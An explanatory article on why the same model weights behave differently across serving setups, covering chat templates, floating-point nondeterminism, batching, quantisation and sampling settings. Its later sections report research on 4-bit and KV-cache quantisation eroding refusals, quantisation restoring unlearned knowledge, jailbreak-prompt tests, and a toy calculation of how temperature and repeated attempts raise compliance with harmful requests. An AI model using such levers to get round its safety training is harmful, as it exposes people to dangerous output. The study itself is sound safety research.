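# Why identical AI model weights behave differently when served differently

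## What lies between a model's weights and the reply a user reads?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers, called weights, learned by training on text. The weights are stored in a file, which the developer can keep private or publish. To use the model, someone must load the file onto hardware and run software that turns a user's message into a reply. This hardware and software are called the serving stack. The settings under which they run the weights, such as numerical precision, the rules for picking words and the limits on length, are called the inference configuration. Two companies can run the same file in different ways, and one company can change how it runs a file from one week to the next. Models served under the same name can therefore behave differently, and a test of one may not predict well how another behaves.

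When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can become a provider by hosting the model and selling access to it. The provider's service for one model is called an endpoint, and customers' programs reach it through a programming interface (API). Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that customers consume a "service object". They define it by the model variant, which is the only item related to the weights, and by the provider, request protocol, usable input length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement.

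### Writing the conversation out

Suppose a user types "What is 2 + 2?" into a service that runs gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. A language model can only continue the text it is given, so the host must write the conversation out as a single run of text, with control symbols that mark who wrote what. The chat template is the rule for doing this. In OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format, a user message consists of an opening symbol, the label "user", a separator symbol, the question, and a closing symbol. The template then opens another message with the label "assistant" and leaves it unfinished, so that the natural continuation is a reply. Without this last step, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a model may continue the user's message instead.

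A system message comes before the user's question. For gpt-oss, it contains the model's name, the cutoff date of its training data, today's date and a line such as "Reasoning: high". That line sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons in text (its chain of thought) before it answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on three levels of effort, and the chain of thought is longer on average at higher levels. If the host omits the line, the model uses medium effort.

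The host controls all of this, and templates do not transfer between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different control symbols, and according to Hugging Face, using the wrong ones makes such models drastically worse. Small errors matter too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, added a start-of-text symbol to every prompt, even after they had applied the correct template themselves and told Ollama not to change the text. In longer conversations, the host also chooses which earlier text to keep. For gpt-oss, OpenAI says to delete the earlier chain of thought once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while the model is still in the middle of using a tool.

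A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The gpt-oss list has 201,088 entries. In OpenAI's worked example, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. For gpt-oss this is 131,072, but a provider may offer less. Li and colleagues found that context length varied more across providers than list prices did.

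### The forward pass

The host then runs the token numbers through the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions called the forward pass. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b as having 36 layers, each with 128 alternative blocks of weights called experts. In each layer, a small routing calculation picks four experts for each token, so only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights are used to process any one token. The forward pass produces a score for every entry in the token list, with higher scores for likelier next tokens.

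A host can change this arithmetic without retraining the model, most obviously by changing the precision, which is the number of bits that hold each number. The fp32 format uses 32 bits, while fp16 and bf16 both use 16. Compared with fp16, bf16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for digits. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared nine ways of running a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family and found that bf16 drifted about eight times further than fp16 from an fp32 reference. Quantisation means storing or computing the numbers with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, to save memory and time. The weights of gpt-oss-120b would fill about 467 gigabytes at 32 bits, 234 at 16 bits, 117 at 8 bits and 58 at 4 bits.

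Hosts also save time by batching, which means processing several users' requests together on the same chip. Current systems let requests join or leave the batch between one token and the next. A cache holds the intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed, so the host does not have to recompute them for each new token. Some software also keeps these results across requests. This is called prefix caching, and it helps when thousands of conversations open with the same long system message.

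The software that does all this is the inference engine, which Pape and colleagues define as standalone software that can load a model and generate text. Of the 200 they counted in January 2026, 121 were packages that users run on their own machines, 51 were managed platforms and 28 were routers, which pass requests on to other hosts. Two of the most widely used are vLLM and SGLang. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, which splits the cache into blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, a technique borrowed from operating systems. The paper reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems, "without affecting the model accuracy at all".

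That claim is plausible for paging alone, which only changes where numbers are stored. But a complete engine also has its own arithmetic routines. Because a computer rounds at almost every step, two engines that add the same numbers in a different order can end with slightly different scores. In the Qwen comparison, changing the engine at fixed precision moved the results about as much as dropping from fp32 to bf16 did.

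### From scores to a token

The engine next turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, then the probability of token i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature thus makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so engines pick the highest-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

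At any other temperature the engine draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. With the setting top-p, as SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* defines it, the engine keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two toy tokens reach 0.91, so the third drops out, and the engine rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. (Top-k, a simpler rule, keeps the k likeliest tokens whatever their probabilities.) An engine that applies temperature before the cut can bring the third token back:

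| Temperature | Probabilities | After top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, none |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.73, 0.27, none |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

Users can often choose the sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, and a request that leaves them out gets the host's defaults. Many developers ship recommended values in a small file beside the weights. SGLang reads that file unless the operator launches it with an option that substitutes generic values, temperature 1 and top-p 1. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* points its customers to the same file, which sets temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. On the toy scores, the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.84 with the developer's values and 0.67 with the generic ones, a difference that a customer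 who never touched a setting would see only in the replies.

Some defaults are harder to spot, such as the repetition penalty of 1.1 in the version of Ollama that Pape and colleagues tested. It reduces the score of any token that has already appeared. If the most likely token in the toy example had come up before, its score would fall from 2 to 1.82 and its probability from 0.67 to 0.62. The penalty may help keep a chatbot from repeating itself, but a model working through arithmetic has to repeat its numbers, and Pape and colleagues found that the penalty badly damaged such reasoning.

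### The loop and the stop

The engine generates a reply one token at a time, appending each chosen token to the text and running the forward pass again. The cache lets it skip most of the computation. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different token early in a reply can change the rest. Random sampling is one source of such differences. Nondeterminism is the broader term for any case in which the same input gives different outputs under the same stated settings.

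The loop ends when the model produces a stop token. In gpt-oss, one stop token marks a finished answer and another marks a request to use a tool. The host or user can also specify words that stop generation, and nearly every service sets an output limit, the maximum number of tokens in a reply. SGLang's basic interface sets this limit to 128 tokens by default.

The output limit, which caps the number of tokens in a reply, is the clearest example of a setting whose effects can be mistaken for a property of the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed only this limit. At 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%, because almost every reply was cut off before it reached an answer. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, with 59.2% of replies still cut off, and at 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. Reasoning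 tokens count toward the same limit. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode and allowed 256 tokens in total, the reasoning used all 256 on average and accuracy was 8.4%. The 51.55% score is more misleading than the 0.08% score because it looks like the result of a mediocre model.

### What the host does with the output

The engine's raw output still contains control symbols, and with gpt-oss it also contains several kinds of message. The model writes its chain of thought to one channel and its answer to another, so the host has to separate them, remove the symbols and pass on the answer. OpenAI advises hosts against showing users the chain of thought, because it did not train that text to the same safety standard. This processing can go wrong, as in a user's report on NVIDIA's developer forum of a hosted gpt-oss-120b endpoint that left the stop symbol in the visible reply and returned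 no reasoning field.

A model calls a tool, such as a weather lookup, by writing the function's name and arguments as text in an agreed format. A parser in the host's software then has to find this text and turn it into a request that a program can execute. Models use different formats, so the operator picks a parser and often a chat template for each model, as vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains. For Mistral's 7B model, vLLM supplies an adapted version of the official template and another that makes simultaneous calls much more reliable but changes the model's instructions by adding its own system prompt about tools.

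The operator's and customer's settings also decide whether a tool call must be well formed. An engine can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it. vLLM does this when the customer requires a tool call or names the function. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM by default lets it write freely and extracts any calls from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed. Constrained decoding guarantees only that a program can read the call, and the model may still fill in a wrong value, such as the wrong city.

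Another program, the harness, often surrounds all this. It supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, executes its tool calls and returns the results to the model. A coding assistant is a harness with a model inside it. OpenAI published reference harnesses for the browsing and programming tools it trained gpt-oss to use, but others can write their own. OpenAI also called its document on gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card, because other parties would build the systems around the weights and decide how to keep those systems safe.

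### Where the weights end

None of the steps so far requires changing the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does change them, and a developer may also release an updated model with different weights under an old name. Differences in how these models behave are a separate matter, because the serving stack may not be the cause.

A quantised copy is a borderline case. Its stored numbers differ from the original's, so under Verma's terminology, in which a checkpoint is the exact model object under test, each quantised version is a separate checkpoint. But the host usually makes the copy, to save memory, and sells it under the original name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats quantisation as a step in serving that yields a derived artifact "under the same nominal identity". The question here is why one name gives several behaviours, so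 it makes sense to count quantisation among the serving differences. A low bit count does not by itself show that a host has departed from the developer's release. OpenAI did the last phase of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights already in a format of 4.25 bits each and published them that way, so the low-precision file is the original.

Even identical weights do not guarantee identical behavior. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models across five software frameworks at 16-bit precision. Four frameworks loaded identical weights. Ollama loaded a copy converted to its own file format, which may shift some numbers slightly, and the researchers counted any such shift as part of the effect of choosing Ollama. With identical weights and greedy decoding, vLLM still differed significantly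 from the baseline on 10 of 11 measures for one model, though it matched the baseline almost exactly for the other two.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), on the further training of large models, concludes that matching the served weights is not enough to match the served model. It proposes comparing the two forward passes operation by operation and repeating the check whenever the deployment changes. Outsiders who buy access through an API cannot do that, but they can compare an endpoint's replies with those of a reference deployment, a copy run as the developer specifies.

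## Why can the same weights answer the same request differently?

Most deployments do not always give the same reply to the same request, even with random sampling turned off, which makes it harder to compare an endpoint with a reference deployment. One reason is rounding error, which varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, causes larger and more lasting differences because it alters every calculation that uses them.

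### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that works like scientific notation and keeps only a fixed number of leading digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains the consequences with a format of three decimal digits. In that format 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1,253.4. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on its order, even on an ordinary computer that keeps about 16 digits:

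$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, the 10²⁰ is so large that adding 0.1 doesn't change it, so the subtraction gives 0. In 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰), the large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A forward pass consists largely of such sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) speeds them up by dividing them among many small processors. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order in which these processors finish does not affect a language model's forward pass, because the forward pass does not use the operations that add results in whatever order they arrive. This contradicts a popular explanation, which is that the processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip therefore combines their results differently each time. The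 lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same answer every time.

The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU program that adds four numbers from one request, a, b, c and d, on two processors. If the request is alone, the program splits the sum between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add a + b + c + d from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip rounds each result to three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. The split sum gives 1,010, because 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

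Batch size changes with traffic, so when a user sends the same request twice, the server may do the arithmetic differently each time. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same complete set of requests would give the same results, but a user cannot see or control the other requests.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

The size of these errors depends on the number format. A bf16 score between 8 and 16 can only take values that are 0.0625 apart. In fp16 the spacing is about 0.008, and in fp32 it is about 0.000001. (Mixing formats within one system can also go wrong, as it did in a 2025 fault in how Anthropic's Claude models selected tokens.)

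Most of the time an error this small does not matter, because the highest-scoring next token is well ahead of the second-highest. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often it does. They ran a Qwen model with half a billion weights on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the top-scoring token at 32,640 steps. In fp16, batching changed the top token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. When they compared formats on one type of GPU, batching changed the top token at 320 steps in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32.

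Even these small rates matter because a reply has many steps. If each step had an independent 0.19% chance of a flip, about 85% of 1,000-token replies would contain at least one, and a single flip can change everything after it.

Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because rounding can change which token has the highest score. Fixing the random seed does not prevent it either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draw repeatable but does not affect the scores used in it.

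Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions came from replies that said "Queens" and diverged later.

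A developer can easily miss the effect of batching because it can depend on the length of the text. In bf16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the results of more than half of the steps at 256 tokens but none at 512, apparently because the GPU software chose the same order of sums for every batch size at the longer length. The same operations on Apple chips gave identical results at every size they checked. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can also change replies significantly under greedy decoding. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the whole chain of thought.

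### Making replies repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the GPU programs, known as kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Standard kernels split the earlier tokens into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the chip is. The new ones use pieces of a fixed size, so 1,000 stored tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

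Making replies repeatable slows down inference. In one test, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang built on the same work.

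Work from 2026 suggests that determinism can reduce throughput much more on a busy server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a system with 10 requests in progress produced 845 tokens per second. Adding an ordinary eleventh request raised this to 931. If that request required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%.

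Several researchers have therefore looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* keeps the fast kernels and checks each token against a deterministic recalculation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe a refinement, MarginGate, which checks a token only when the two highest scores are close. On Llama 3.1 8B, it checked about 19% of steps. *CoRun* relies on the fact that most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates tokens. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with *CoRun* and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

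Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to widen the gap between its two highest scores. On the GSM8K maths problems, this reduced the share of replies that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Because the training changes the weights, it does not help a host that wants to serve a developer's model as released.

Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to one combination of hardware, software version, number format and number of GPUs, so two providers with different setups could each make their service repeatable and still give different answers to the same request.

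### Does batching change refusals?

A change of wording in a biography is harmless, but the same mechanism could in principle turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Kadadekar tested this with harmful requests and other safety prompts, using ordinary knowledge questions for comparison (*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, 2026). In three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, automatic scoring found that changing the batch size changed 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the others. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed replies and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. In many of the others, the model had still refused but in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it rests on one person's reading.

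In a larger test of 15 models, safety and knowledge results changed about equally often, so the apparent concentration of changes in safety prompts did not hold up. The share of safety results that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Of the replies that switched between refusing and complying, 159 moved towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The best predictor of a model's fragility was how often batching changed the text of its replies at all.

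Kadadekar also checked whether the flips came from the kernels. On 55 prompts whose results had changed before, standard vLLM changed the result again on 22, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode changed none. Those prompts were selected for being sensitive, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often results change in ordinary traffic. A separate test found no overall effect from the content of the other requests in the batch, but it could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more. In that test, 28 of the 31 replies that flipped moved towards compliance, which deserves a larger study.

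On this evidence, batching adds a little noise to safety results for small models and does not push them consistently in one direction. There is no comparable test of very large models. Kadadekar advises operators to check quantisation first, because quantisation had much larger effects in related experiments.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. In the simplest version, the host picks a step size Δ for a group of weights and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of it:

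$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here N is the number of bits. Suppose the weight with the largest absolute value in the group is −0.8. With 4 bits, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, and there are 16 levels, from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.237 rounds to 0.2. With 8 bits, there are 256 levels, the step is 0.00625, and the same weight rounds to 0.2375. The 4-bit error of 0.037 is 74 times larger than the 8-bit error of 0.0005.

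Errors from quantisation, unlike those from batching, are the same for every request. A host could run a 4-bit copy with batch-invariant kernels and get repeatable replies that differ from those of the original model. Hosts do not always disclose the precision they use, and researchers have developed statistical tests to detect quantised endpoints from outside.

There are many ways to make a 4-bit copy. The common program mlx-lm gives each group of 64 weights its own step size. The methods AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose rounded values that disturb the model less. llama.cpp, a program people often use to run models on their own computers, offers a range of formats, such as Q8_0 (8-bit) and Q4_K_M (nominally 4-bit, but closer to 5 bits per weight).

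The loss of quality is usually small at 8 bits and varies at 4. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested a model on questions about the world of Harry Potter, which its training data had covered. It scored 66.9 at full precision, 65.7 at 8 bits and 50.5 at 4 bits. On questions about BBC news articles, the scores were 55.2, 54.1 and 48.2. Some conversions fail. Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia made a GPTQ copy of a Qwen model that was so badly broken that Kaya excluded it from the analysis.

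### Random flips and consistent shifts

A quantised copy will often treat a particular prompt differently from the original, but this does not show that quantisation made the model less safe. If ten prompts change from refusal to compliance and ten change the other way, the refusal rate stays the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights to distinguish changes in individual answers from an overall loss of safety. Kaya used greedy decoding and confirmed on two of the models that the same copy gave the same text every time, so batching could not explain differences between the original and the quantised copy.

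In the main test, Kaya took 562 harmful requests, began each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the reply contained what the request asked for. The table shows the share of prompts on which this judgement changed after quantisation, and the net change in the rate of harmful replies.

| Model | 8-bit: prompts changed | 8-bit: net change (points) | 4-bit: prompts changed | 4-bit: net change (points) |
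|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

The 8-bit copies changed the result on many prompts but barely changed the rates. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B did the same on a larger scale. Only the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted mostly in one direction, with 68 prompts changing towards harmful content and 33 away from it. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if each change were equally likely to go either way. Kaya also labelled some of the replies by hand and got a larger estimate of the shift, 19.4 points (uncertainty range 6 to 33), so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

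The pattern changed when Kaya used jailbreak prompts (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals) and did not force the start of the reply. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of these prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so its lower compliance does not mean it had become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3-4B showed none in either test.

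To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this, Kaya then made copies with errors as large as the real rounding errors but in a shuffled or random pattern. On average, these shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 0.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −1.1, far less than the real 4-bit copies did. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error appeared to reverse the original shifts in both models, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. The effect therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between 4-bit copies. An AWQ copy reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M copies showed neither.

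Quality checks may not catch these shifts. Kaya made a version of Llama-3.2-3B with errors half the usual size. It assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original did, yet its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

Kadadekar (2026) found much larger effects in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to 7 billion weights. In seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while scores on quality tests held steady or improved. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B had the largest drop, while its text-similarity score rose by 8 points. By contrast, the llama.cpp formats from Q4_K_M up to Q8_0 changed the refusal rate by at most 3 points, according to an AI judge. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470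 answers and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

Kadadekar and Kaya report different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant shift. They made their copies with different software, and one tested plainly harmful requests while the other tested jailbreaks. Either difference could explain the disagreement. They agree that Q4_K_M has little effect on most of the small models they tested, and that a label such as "4-bit" is too coarse to predict how a copy will behave.

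### Rounding the cache

A host can also quantise the cache of intermediate results without changing the weights. The cache holds lists of numbers, known as keys and values, that the model uses to generate each new token, and it takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. Unlike rounding errors in the weights, which are fixed when the weights are quantised, rounding errors in the cache depend on the conversation.

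Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Their main measure was the share of refusals at 16-bit precision that turned into compliance when the cache had fewer bits. It varied enormously between models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache.
- Mistral-7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits, even though its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse.
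- Llama 3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits.
- Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

This measure counts changes in one direction only, so it cannot by itself separate random flips from a consistent shift. But noise is unlikely to explain the larger figures, because Qwen lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache, which suggests that small disturbances rarely affect these prompts. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B complied with many more harmful requests but also refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, so it had largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones rather than simply becoming more compliant.

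Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where each one represents the information that leads to a refusal. Suppose one number in each list ranges over 30 units and another over 1 unit, and a 4-bit cache uses one scale for both. The scale covers 30 units in 15 steps, so each step is 2 units wide, and almost all variation in the second number disappears. If that number matters for refusals, the model stops refusing. Giving each number its own scale fixes this for some models. In others, the numbers that matter are the ones with the widest range, so separate scales don't help, and the host has to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

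Most of these tests simulated the rounding, but the researchers also tested vLLM with 8-bit floating-point caches. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1% with a more precise one. An 8-bit cache is therefore less safe than the results for 8-bit weights might suggest.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes want a trained model to lose specific knowledge, such as private data or the text of a copyrighted book. Retraining from scratch without that material is expensive, so they train the model further to suppress it, a process called machine unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

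In one test, the original model scored 99.8 for reproducing the books word for word, and a model that had never seen them scored 14.3. Unlearning reduced the original model's score to 13.0, about the same as the model that had never seen the books, but rounding its weights to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave results similar to simple rounding. At 8 bits, the knowledge mostly stayed suppressed.

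Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes each weight very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose it moves the weight in the earlier example from 0.237 to 0.229. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.2, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 0.2375 and 0.23125, and the change survives. A small change survives 4-bit rounding only if it moves the weight across a boundary between two levels, and with a step of 0.1, a change of 0.008 does so only about 8% of the time. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that with two common methods on Llama-3.2-1B, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the changed weights moved by at least half a step. The 4-bit model is therefore nearly the same as a 4-bit copy of the original, including the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

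This shift is consistent and its direction is predictable. The evidence on refusals doesn't clearly show 4-bit rounding undoing safety training in the same way, even though that training also comes late in a model's development. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied less often, and most Q4_K_M copies barely changed. Unlearning may be an extreme case because its methods aim for very small changes. Zhang and colleagues note that it typically uses much lower learning rates than ordinary training, and so makes smaller adjustments at each step.

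*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) later found the same contrast between 4 and 8 bits with Llama-2-7B, and Khan and Sohel's *DurableUn* (2026) found it with seven methods on Llama 3 8B. But the knowledge does not always return. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects survived both 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation on the news, Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge tests, though general ability fell somewhat at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports another, which kept a memorisation score for the Harry Potter books at 0.87 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 94.02 for a 4-bit copy of the original model. Khan and Sohel want researchers to report forgetting at 4 bits as a standard measure, because a model can pass a privacy audit in bf16 and then reveal the same data at the precision its users receive.

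## What do sampling settings and reasoning effort change?

Customers rarely choose the precision at which a host runs a model, but they can often choose the sampling settings and the reasoning effort. Either can change whether a model solves a problem or refuses a harmful request.

### Why some developers now fix the sampling settings

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published the weights of its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. After users reported strange benchmark scores, Moonshot traced "a significant portion" of the cases to misused sampling settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It changed its own API so that thinking mode runs only at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. The API also began to check that customers send the model's earlier thinking back with each new request. Otherwise, a customer's program could drop reasoning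 that the model still needed, as happens when a program deletes gpt-oss's chain of thought in the middle of a tool call.

Wrong sampling values can do a lot of damage to a reasoning model's replies because they are so long. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per attempt when it runs AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. If the tokens that top-p would discard have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 10,000-token chain of thought generated without top-p would contain about 100 of them. One bad token can send the rest of the reasoning wrong. A temperature near zero avoids these tokens but can trap a model in a loop, because the likeliest continuation of a repeated passage is often another repeat.

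Published scores also apply to the specific settings used in testing. Moonshot's 98.4% on AIME 2025 is an average over 32 attempts at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, so someone who tests the model once at temperature 0.2 and gets a lower score has measured a different configuration.

The rule applies only to Moonshot's own API, so the company also built a check of these settings into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for other hosts that it released with a later model, Kimi K2.6. The verifier first tests whether an endpoint enforces the limits on temperature, top-p and other parameters, and it runs benchmarks only if the endpoint passes every test.

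Because Moonshot's API enforces the temperature setting, researchers cannot use it to test the model at other temperatures or to reduce the variation between replies by lowering the temperature. They have to run each test many times and average the results, or host the weights themselves.

### Temperature, repeated attempts and refusals

By 2023, researchers had found that changing the sampling settings alone could weaken the refusals of some open models. A toy calculation shows how. Suppose that after a harmful request the model has only two possible first words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and that the refusal's score is 4 points higher. By the softmax formula, the probability of the compliant word at temperature T is

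$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

With greedy decoding, this model refuses every time. At other temperatures, the chance of a compliant answer depends on how often the user tries:

| Temperature | One attempt | At least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 71.9% | over 99.9% |

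Top-p can remove the compliant word entirely. At temperature 1, the refusal has a probability of 98.2%. This alone exceeds a top-p of 0.95, so the engine discards the compliant word and the model always refuses. At temperature 2, the refusal has a probability of only 88.1%, so the compliant word stays in. In this example, a host that used Moonshot's values would never return a harmful answer, while a host that kept the temperature at 1 but switched top-p off would return one about once in 56 replies.

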